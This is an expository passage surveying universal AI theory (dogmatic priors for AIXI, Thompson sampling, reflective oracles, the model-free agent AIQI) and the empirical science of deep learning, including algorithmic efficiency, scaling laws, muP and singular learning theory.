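Leike and Hutter showed that a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring at all. Their construction works for any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as "always pull lever A". It starts with an ordinary universal prior and treats its mixture of environments as a single hypothesis. It then adds a "hell" hypothesis that makes the same forecasts while the agent follows the rule, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent breaks it. For example, the hell hypothesis might have ten times the weight of the ordinary one, so that the weights are 10/11 and 1/11.

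Measure future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that following the rule is worth 0.3. Breaking it is worth at most

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0+\tfrac{1}{11}\times 1\approx 0.09$$

so the agent obeys. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything an obedient agent sees, so the odds between them stay at 10 to 1 however long it lives. The agent will consider disobeying only if obedience comes to be worth less than about 0.09, and a larger weight on hell lowers that threshold as far as one likes. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It is a legitimate universal prior, because every computable environment still has some positive weight.

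The same change would be nearly harmless for a predictor, because the ordinary hypothesis still has 1/11 of the weight, so the extra loss could never exceed log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. But an agent only sees the results of what it does, so a false belief about disobedience can keep it from disobeying and seeing evidence that the belief is wrong.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than chance. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule in its prior gets every third bit right. The agent will keep following that rule for an average reward of 1/3, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. An agent that cares only about the next reward is immune, because hell would come after that reward. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the construction to cases where the Bayesian mixture isn't itself one of the environments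 on the list. The extended version gives each environment a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the rule and sends it to hell if it doesn't, and puts most of the weight on the twin.

Nobody would choose such a prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the universal computers behind it unnatural. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by asking how easily universal computers simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. One could require the computer to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter's result is therefore weak evidence that a sensibly designed AIXI would misbehave, but much stronger evidence against any general guarantee that AIXI does well with every universal computer.

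AIXI is still optimal only in the sense that it has the highest expected reward under its own prior. But with a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to that maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal computer. Hutter's theorem about smaller classes of environments, such as repeated games, still holds.

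### Thompson sampling and its price

Even if no agent can do well in every environment from the start, one might still learn to do well in the long run. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero in every environment in a given class. The strong version requires this on practically every course of events. The weak version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making bad mistakes if they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent meets either standard in all deterministic computable environments. For reasonable ways of discounting the future, no deterministic agent meets the strong standard, even with unlimited computation. Some uncomputable agents meet the weak one.

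One way to meet it is to add a separate drive to explore. Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, behaves like AIXI most of the time but has phases in which it tries to gain as much information as possible. In doing so, it takes actions that its evidence strongly suggests are very harmful or dangerous.

A simpler method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and was originally used to choose between options like slot machines. The agent picks one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It acts as if that environment were the real one for about as many steps as it plans ahead, then updates its weights and picks again.

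In the example with lever B, suppose that B has started to give rewards, but the hypotheses in which it has done so have a total weight of only 1/200. AIXI will never find out. The Thompson agent picks one of those hypotheses once in 200 draws on average. With 100 rounds per draw, it should try B within about 20,000 rounds. Until it does, nothing it sees counts against those hypotheses, so its chance of picking one doesn't fall.

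Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this works for any countable list of environments that contains the true one. The expected gap shrinks to zero for any prior that gives every environment on the list positive weight. If the environment also lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the agent discounts the future in a suitable way, its average regret per round, measured against the best policy for the true environment, also goes to zero. The guarantee does not cover the strong version, because the agent keeps trying things that turn out badly, though less and less often. It also does not specify how long any of this takes.

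Thompson sampling can also do much worse than the Bayesian method in the short run. Suppose there are 1,001 levers, where the first pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent that plans for 1,000 rounds stays with the first lever and earns 10 less in total than an agent that knew the best lever. A Thompson agent tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and earns about 500 less.

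Traps are the more serious problem. Once an agent is in a trap it can never escape, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore traps, since one might contain a hidden reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) develops this into the argument that asymptotic optimality dooms an agent in a world where exploration can be fatal. AIXI, by contrast, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

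So AIXI's tendency to stop exploring has an advantage as well as a drawback. It leaves the agent dependent on its prior forever, but an agent that never stopped exploring would eventually try anything it couldn't rule out. Most people would want something in between, such as an agent that explores freely where mistakes do little harm and asks someone about the rest. But that agent would need to know which mistakes do little harm, and the theory of a learner that starts without this knowledge can't supply it.

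### Why AIXI cannot model itself or its equals

All these guarantees assume that the true environment is on the agent's list. AIXI's list contains environments that programs can simulate, at least approximately. AIXI itself is harder to compute than anything on that list, so the list excludes any environment that contains another AIXI or the machine AIXI runs on.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. In AIXI's model, nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses actions. A real machine, however, is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the environment it must model, and somebody could damage or reprogram the hardware it runs on.

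Theorists call the part of this problem that concerns other agents the "grain of truth" problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some weight to the strategy the other really uses. Their play then ends up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition on their beliefs is very hard to meet. Suppose that two players each assume the other chooses moves with fixed odds. Both learn from experience, so their odds change, and both assumptions are false. We could add the second player's real strategy to the list of strategies the first player considers possible. But the first player would then have different beliefs and a different best strategy, which might not be on the second player's list. If we add that one too, the second player's strategy changes,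 and so on. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues describe this circle and conclude that the list must be rich enough to contain the best strategies of agents who use that same list.

Solomonoff's predictor could forecast the agent's actions as well as its observations, treating the agent as one more pattern in the data. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on a very simple environment, in which every action is a 0 or a 1 and the agent gets the same number back as its reward. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably sure that the reward will match the action. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic environment of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the sequences that cause the failure, so the idea may still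 work.

### Reflective oracles and embedded agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit in California, gave a better-developed answer. They faced the problem Putnam had raised for computable predictors: a program that can consult a prediction of its own output can do the opposite. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided the contradiction by letting the predictor answer at random in borderline cases.

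Their "reflective oracle" is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Will this program print a 1 with a probability above p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above ½, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would print a 0, and if it always answered no, the program would print a 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random, so there is no contradiction. Players of matching pennies, where one wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, reach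 the same solution by tossing their coins.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the device in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their list contains every environment that a program can compute with the oracle's help. The best policy for a Bayesian agent with that list is also computable with the oracle, so the list includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor generalized the construction and showed that it also covers agents that use Thompson sampling in games whose rules they don't know.

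No computer can provide a reflective oracle, but a program can produce guesses about one that eventually settle on the right answers. Nobody has proved that a program can do the same for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think the reflective version is an excellent approach to embeddedness and may even be a better starting point for approximations. They also point out that it still assumes unlimited computation, which is a serious limitation. This makes it unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve its own program, since making it faster would have no obvious value.

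Meulemans and colleagues go further and remove the boundary between the agent and its environment. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes" that contain the agent, and it predicts its own actions along with everything else. What it learns about itself can change its beliefs about other agents. If two agents run similar programs, a universe that contains both has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the shared code appears only once. An agent whose prior favours short programs therefore expects some similarity between itself and other agents from the start.

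This can change what the agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, let two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so an ordinary agent defects. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected value of 3q and defecting has an expected value of q + 5(1 − q). Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating gets 3 and defecting gets 1.

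Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory, and they have argued about it for decades. Critics object that the agent's choice doesn't cause its twin's choice, so an agent that defects does better whatever the twin has decided. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view as rational for embedded agents, but their main theorem doesn't depend on it. They prove that if the agents' lists contain the true universe, the agents' behaviour converges to something very close to an equilibrium in which each responds as well as possible to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so the problem of exploration remains.

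To satisfy the condition, they define a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They prove that one exists, which gives theorists an alternative to reflective oracles. But it has to cover every computable universe, so by Putnam's argument no computer could run it exactly.

### AIQI, an agent without a model of its environment

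AIXI, the Thompson agent and the embedded agents all learn how the environment works and use that knowledge to choose actions. Many practical reinforcement-learning systems are "model-free", meaning they learn directly which actions lead to high reward. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026), Kim and Lee introduced a model-free agent called AIQI and proved that it can be close to optimal in general environments. Whether any model-free agent could do this had been an open problem.

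AIQI chooses actions by predicting their returns. An action's return is the total discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels. The agent can't know the return until those steps are over, so every N steps it inserts a past return into its record, next to the action it belongs to. A Bayesian mixture, like Solomonoff's but made up of hypotheses about returns, then predicts the return that would follow each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

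The agent chooses the action with the highest predicted return, without working out what would happen next or what it would do after that. At first, it predicts the returns from its own poor behaviour. Choosing actions by these predictions improves its behaviour a little, later predictions reflect the improvement, and the process repeats.

Kim and Lee proved that for any tolerance above zero, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its expected future reward eventually stays within that tolerance of the best achievable. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's, AIQI eventually meets a tolerance of 0.1 if it looks 66 steps ahead, uses 1,000 levels of return, inserts a return every 104 steps and acts at random once in 1,000 steps. AIXI can't match this guarantee because it is deterministic, and no deterministic agent can meet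 a tolerance below ¼ in every computable environment.

The theorem gives no time limit, and the time could be very long. If a reward requires ten particular moves in a row, with two options at each step and no intermediate rewards, random actions at that rate will produce the sequence about once in 10³³ attempts. AIQI also never stops taking random actions, so if there are traps, it will eventually fall into one.

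The proof also needs a grain of truth, meaning that the list of hypotheses must contain the true returns of AIQI's own behaviour. But that behaviour depends on the list. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to show that a suitable list exists. Removing the model of the environment therefore leaves the problem of self-reference in place and extends it to settings with no other agent. AIXI doesn't have the problem there, because it never has to predict its own choices.

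They also ran a version with context trees, AIQI-CTW, on three of Veness's tasks: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. With the same computing time, it got more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW because it doesn't search. But they had cut MC-AIXI-CTW's search and training to keep the runs short. Given far more computation, MC-AIXI-CTW can play all three nearly optimally, so the comparison only shows that AIQI-CTW does better when computation is scarce.

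AIQI suggests that an agent can behave well in the long run without an explicit model of the environment or a search through possible futures. AIQI and AIXI both need a broad list of hypotheses that includes the truth, a prior over that list and a way to choose the action that looks best. To come close to optimal in every environment, an agent also needs to keep exploring, which AIXI does not do. Models may still be important, because simulating the environment may be one of the simplest ways for a program to predict returns.

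A further theorem shows one thing AIQI loses by giving up the model. Suppose a round earns 1 if the player makes move 1 every time, 0 if the player starts with move 1 and then makes any other move, and 0.3 if the player starts with a different move. AIQI learns by watching a clumsy player who, after starting with move 1, completes the sequence only 15% of the time. It correctly predicts an average return of 0.15 for that start, so it prefers a different one that earns 0.3. AIXI can learn the rules of the game from the same record and work out that it should play move 1 every time. A model lets an agent learn from other people's mistakes without copying them, which matters for any system that learns mostly from records of what others did.

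## From 2012: deep learning by trial and error, and the search for a theory that explains it

While theorists repaired AIXI, engineers made much faster progress with systems that did not come from any theory of the best learner. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs. The right label was not among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto took a type of network from the 1980s, made it large and trained it on 1.2 million labelled images. They kept several techniques because they lowered the error in their tests.

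### Good results without a guarantee

The theorems that grew out of Valiant's definition of learning did little to explain results like this. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and it reached an error of about 14%. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes about 51 million bits to write down. For a network of that size, the standard formula requires more than 250 million photographs to guarantee an error of at most 14%.

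Zhang and colleagues then gave every photograph a random label. The same kind of network learned all 50,000 labels and, inevitably, did no better than chance on new photographs. An explanation based only on the functions a network can represent applies equally to both runs, so it can't explain why only one generalized. The rest of the explanation must come from the data and the inductive bias of the training procedure.

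In December 2017 the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in a prize speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemy had produced useful things, such as dyes and metalworking techniques, but he wanted firmer foundations for systems that people's health might depend on. One of his examples was batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training and usually speeds training up. Its inventors had said it works by keeping the distribution of those signals stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that this explanation was wrong by adding noise that made the distribution less stable and finding that the technique still helped. Engineers continued to use it.

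Yann LeCun, then in charge of AI research at Facebook, replied that engineering often comes before theory. He added that the demand for theory had once led researchers to neglect neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked. Both men had a point. Researchers would have missed deep learning if they had waited for theorems, but without knowing why a technique works, they can't tell when it will stop working.

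*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests why trial and error works unusually well in AI. Researchers can train a system directly on the measure they judge it by, look at the score and try again, whereas doctors, for practical and ethical reasons, can't test thousands of versions of a treatment this way. As a result, AI's capabilities can improve much faster than anyone's understanding of them.

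### What the bitter lesson recommends

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, compared methods that build in what people know about a subject with general methods that keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He argued that over 70 years the general methods had worked far better. People sometimes cite the essay as a defence of trial and error, but Sutton wasn't comparing trial and error with theory.

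In chess, many researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 did so mainly by searching very deeply. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton found the same pattern in Go and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the people who had supplied it, but it eventually held the systems back by making them more complicated and less able to benefit from more computation. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep benefiting from it.

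This is a criticism of Feigenbaum and Lenat's plan to write knowledge down by hand, not an argument for an unprincipled collection of techniques. Sutton thought the contents of minds are far too complex to write down, and that designers should build in only the general methods for finding and capturing that complexity. On this point he is closer to Solomonoff than to Minsky.

But the lesson doesn't identify the right general method. Levin's universal search is about as general as a method can be, and it can use any amount of computation, but so inefficiently that it is useless for most practical problems. Someone who accepts everything Sutton wrote can still ask for a theory that explains why training a large network works so much better.

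### Where the gains in efficiency came from

If deep learning lacks an important principle, its past improvements may give some idea of how much finding that principle would help. Researchers usually measure an improvement by how much it reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They count computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. If an old method needs 100 times as many FLOPs as a new one, the gain is 100×.

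In a 2013 review, Katja Grace found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems had improved fairly smoothly, in small steps. Hernandez and Brown cite this finding in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) but warn that such estimates take a lot of judgment. Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated in 2024 that the algorithms behind such models had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains like these mostly to many incremental changes.

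The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, is a good example of incremental progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* (2026) reported that the time fell from about 45 minutes to under two over 82 documented steps, a total speedup of 33×, or about 4.4% per step on average. Each 1% took roughly 16 hours of work, though this estimate is very uncertain, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A good theory might have saved them some of that time.

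But a contest with a small, fixed target can't detect a change that helps only in much larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such changes. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it took to reach the same loss. Most changes had cut the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. All the changes since the LSTM, the standard network for language before the transformer, had together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

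They next trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each type improved. A transformer with the older components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one. The LSTM improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage over it grew with computation. For example, if a 10× advantage doubled with every tenfold increase in computation, it would reach 320× in a run 100,000 times larger.

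Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the level that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023. The total gain at that level was about 3,360×. Switching from the LSTM to an early form of transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data, which came from a correction to the scaling laws, contributed a factor of 3.7. All the other changes they included together contributed a factor of only 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of the total.

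The 352× figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so the figure depends on extending the curve by about five powers of ten. Over that range, small errors in the slope can change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might have improved the LSTM. Still, the gap widened within the range they measured, which is reasonable evidence against treating every improvement as a fixed multiplier.

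The rate of progress also can't be a single number if some improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same design. The transformers' efficiency seems to rise by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer. So a rapid rise in measured efficiency doesn't prove that researchers are still finding new ideas.

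These experiments left out changes in training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that better data explained most of what people called algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by pairing published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs and evaluated them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice.

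Over six years, better data produced a 12.0× gain and better recipes a 3.7× gain. The earliest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The latest contained text that a trained classifier had selected, from a far larger part of the web, as likely to improve a model. The combined gain was about 1.57× a year, or 15× over the six years, well below the 44× from multiplying the two separate gains.

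Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many changes to the recipe stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that barely shows up in an experiment with small models. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text. The two studies don't contradict each other because they measured different things, and neither measured how much data and architecture contribute in frontier models.

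What these gains suggest about a missing principle depends on which kind matters most. If most of the gain came from hundreds of small, unrelated improvements, a theory would have little to unify, although it might help people find such improvements faster. If it came from better data, that would suggest a need for a theory of what makes data useful, the problem that Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity was meant to address. If it came from a rare change of architecture, a theory that explained that change might lead to another.

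Nobody derived the transformer, the most valuable change in Gundlach and colleagues' list, from such a theory. Its designers at Google found it by trial and error. They wanted a network whose training they could spread over many processors at once, and in 2017 they tested it on translation. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a change may look modest, or even harmful, in small experiments, and large experiments are too expensive to run on every idea. A theory that could predict how an architecture will improve with scale would be very useful for choosing which ideas to test in large experiments.

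OpenAI's figures also suggest that progress is uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply. In the OpenAI post with these figures, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and says that deep learning has a long history of simple insights that everyone missed for years. This is weak evidence that more such insights remain, because OpenAI didn't disclose what had changed. Even a major insight might take time to improve capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computation to exploit them, so a large improvement in algorithms would not produce an arbitrarily large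 gain in capability.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think a theory able to predict the behaviour of deep networks is already emerging. They point out that researchers can record every parameter and every signal in a network and know the exact rule by which training changes it, which scientists can't do with a brain or an economy. The interactions among billions of parts make such a theory difficult to develop, but they offer five lines of evidence that simple regularities exist.

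One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Suppose that a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn and has to learn a total multiplier $s$. Let $a$ be the product of the weights. If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a)$$

Learning is slow while $a$ is small, then speeds up, then levels off as $a$ approaches $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.01, it takes about 1.9 units of time to reach 90% of $s$ when $s$ is 2, and about 3.4 units when $s$ is 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that deep networks without nonlinear parts learn this way, starting with the strongest patterns in the data. More realistic networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones.

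Another line of evidence comes from treating a network as infinitely wide. Theorists can then describe the neurons as a population without tracking each one, much as physicists describe a gas without tracking each molecule. The network's behaviour is "lazy" or "rich", depending on how the initial weights shrink as the width grows. In the lazy case, its internal features stay almost fixed, and training only changes how the network combines them. In the rich case, the features themselves adapt to the data. Real networks can show either behaviour, but the lazy case is much easier to analyse and much less like the networks people use.

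Simple laws also describe some measurements of real training runs. Suppose the loss near a solution is a bowl with curvature $\lambda$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the curvature is above $2/\eta$ (20 for a learning rate of 0.1), each step overshoots the bottom and lands further away than it started. When researchers train a typical network on all its data at every step, the curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it, because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions. Theorists can now predict much of this motion, but they can't fully explain why the curvature rises.

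The evidence from universality is that different networks often learn similar features, even from different kinds of data. Simon and colleagues admit that the degree of similarity depends on how one measures it. This line of evidence seems weaker than the others for now, because it gives a reason to expect a common explanation without providing one. The theory's practical uses come mainly from scaling laws and the study of hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training.

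### Scaling laws and the Chinchilla correction

Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, found that a model's loss on new data falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and its computation grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind wrote the relationship as

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs, using natural logarithms to calculate the loss, and got $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

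Because the exponents are small, reducing the loss takes large increases in model size and data. By this formula, halving the part of the loss due to limited model size takes a model 7.7 times as large, and halving the part due to limited data takes almost 12 times as much text.

The law helps a developer divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Training takes roughly $6ND$ FLOPs, so a larger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

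They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability, and it took much less computation to run because it was a quarter of the size.

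Gundlach and colleagues report that later studies traced the error in the earlier rule to small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a warm-up period at the start of training that didn't change with model size. For two years, developers who followed that rule wasted some computation on models that were too large for their data. The corrected rule, which was also empirical, saved a lot of computation, but its constants remain uncertain. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the DeepMind data in 2024, they got a data exponent of about 0.37 instead of 0.28.

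Nobody has a generally accepted explanation for the shape of the curve. One proposal, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, is that a model learns a large number of separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose that the need for skill number $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that lacking a skill costs the same loss each time the model needs it. After the model has learned $n$ skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

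$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law with the same exponent α. If the number of skills a network can hold grows in proportion to its size, its loss also follows a power law in size. The argument is attractive, but it explains the power law in the loss by assuming one in the data. Other proposals start from the geometry of the data or from how networks store many features in limited space. Simon and colleagues would count a theory as successful if it could use measurements of the data and the network to predict the exponents before training. They say no theory can yet do this reliably in realistic settings.

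### Choosing settings for a large model on a small one

A developer also needs to choose the learning rate. If it is too low, training wastes computation, and if it is too high, training may fail. The best value usually changes with the size of the network, and trying dozens of values on the largest models would take too much computation.

The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules for changing such settings as a network gets wider. In a hidden layer, each neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. A common training method called Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of the error signal. On similar examples most of these changes push the sum in the same direction, so the sum changes by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. If somebody makes the network 32 times as wide without changing the learning rate,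 each step disturbs the neuron's signal about 32 times as much. To keep the effect the same, one sets

$$\eta=\frac{\eta_0}{n}$$

and looks for the best $\eta_0$ on a small network. The initial weights and the output layer have their own rules. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the full set by asking which choices keep training stable at infinite width while still letting the features change. In other words, they wanted a network in the rich case, and μP gives one.

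In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the best settings carry over from small networks to large ones. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. This version did better than the published model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. They also tuned a model with 13 million parameters and used its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. It too beat the published version, and the whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once.

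This is probably the best example of theory replacing trial and error in deep learning, because the rules came from a calculation and saved money on a realistic model. The theory replaces only part of the search, since somebody still has to find $\eta_0$ by trying values. Simon and colleagues also point out that the calculation applies to infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the best settings stop changing at practical widths. Researchers are extending the method to deeper networks.

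### What singular learning theory measures

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which applies Bayesian statistics to models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. This is common in neural networks. For example, if a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without changing what the network does. Counting the parameters of such a model exaggerates its complexity.

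The theory measures complexity by how quickly the set of good parameter settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. For small $\varepsilon$, and ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Theorists call $\lambda$ the learning coefficient. In an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters it equals $d/2$, and in a neural network it can be much smaller.

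If a model has two weights between 0 and 1 and its loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the only perfect setting is the one where both weights are zero, and $\lambda=1$. Settings with a loss below 0.0001 cover about 0.008% of the square of possible settings. If the loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$ instead, every setting in which either weight is zero is perfect, and $\lambda=1/2$. Settings with a loss below 0.0001 then cover about 5.6% of the square. Lowering this threshold by a factor of 100 shrinks the region below it by a factor of 100 in the first model but only about 7 in the second, which is roughly as complex as a model with one weight.

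A Bayesian learner that averages over all settings of the weights has a regret of about $\lambda\ln n$ after $n$ examples, measured against the best fixed setting. With a million examples, that is 13.8 when $\lambda=1$ and 6.9 when $\lambda=1/2$, though a correction makes the second figure slightly smaller. A large network can therefore learn from much less data than its number of parameters suggests, if its good settings fill enough space. Similarly, a hypothesis is easy for Solomonoff's predictor to learn if it starts with a high prior probability.

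Researchers can't calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, so they estimate it by sampling settings close to the trained one. They look for sudden changes in the estimate during training, which may show that the network has begun to solve its task in a new way. The main difficulty is that the theorems describe a Bayesian learner that considers all settings at once, whereas real training follows a single path. Simon and colleagues treat the approach as another way to develop the kind of theory they want.

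### Doubts about the theory

Researchers have tried to explain neural networks for decades, and sceptics take their lack of success as a sign that no theory exists. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that far more people now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades. The reply is fairly good, because both the scaling laws and μP date from 2017 or later and depended on experiments that earlier theorists couldn't have run. But it explains only why success might come late. Researchers have also failed to predict scaling exponents despite years of effort and plenty of data, and that remains a reason for doubt even if the field is young.

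It is also possible that frontier models are too complicated. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of a complete language model to take a long time, but they argue that theories of small parts are already useful. μP is good evidence for this, since people could use it without understanding what the network had learned. It is much less certain that theories of parts will ever combine into one, since a law about learning rates and a law about the value of data may have little in common.

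Simon and colleagues argue that the field needs theories of both data and networks, and that the two belong to the same project. This concedes a lot to people who say it needs only a theory of data. The no-free-lunch theorem already implies that networks succeed because the world's data have a certain structure, and Patel and Han's results suggest that better data brought larger gains than better recipes, at least in small models. Nobody has a mathematical description of natural text that comes close to capturing what a language model learns from it, and finding one may be the hardest part of the programme.

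Finally, AI systems may work out the theory before people do. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to suddenly solve the problem alone, and expected expert humans to stay involved. These predictions looked less certain by December. Genewein and colleagues list several major mathematical results that AI had produced by then, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Pachocki thinks a similar run of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, though he notes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

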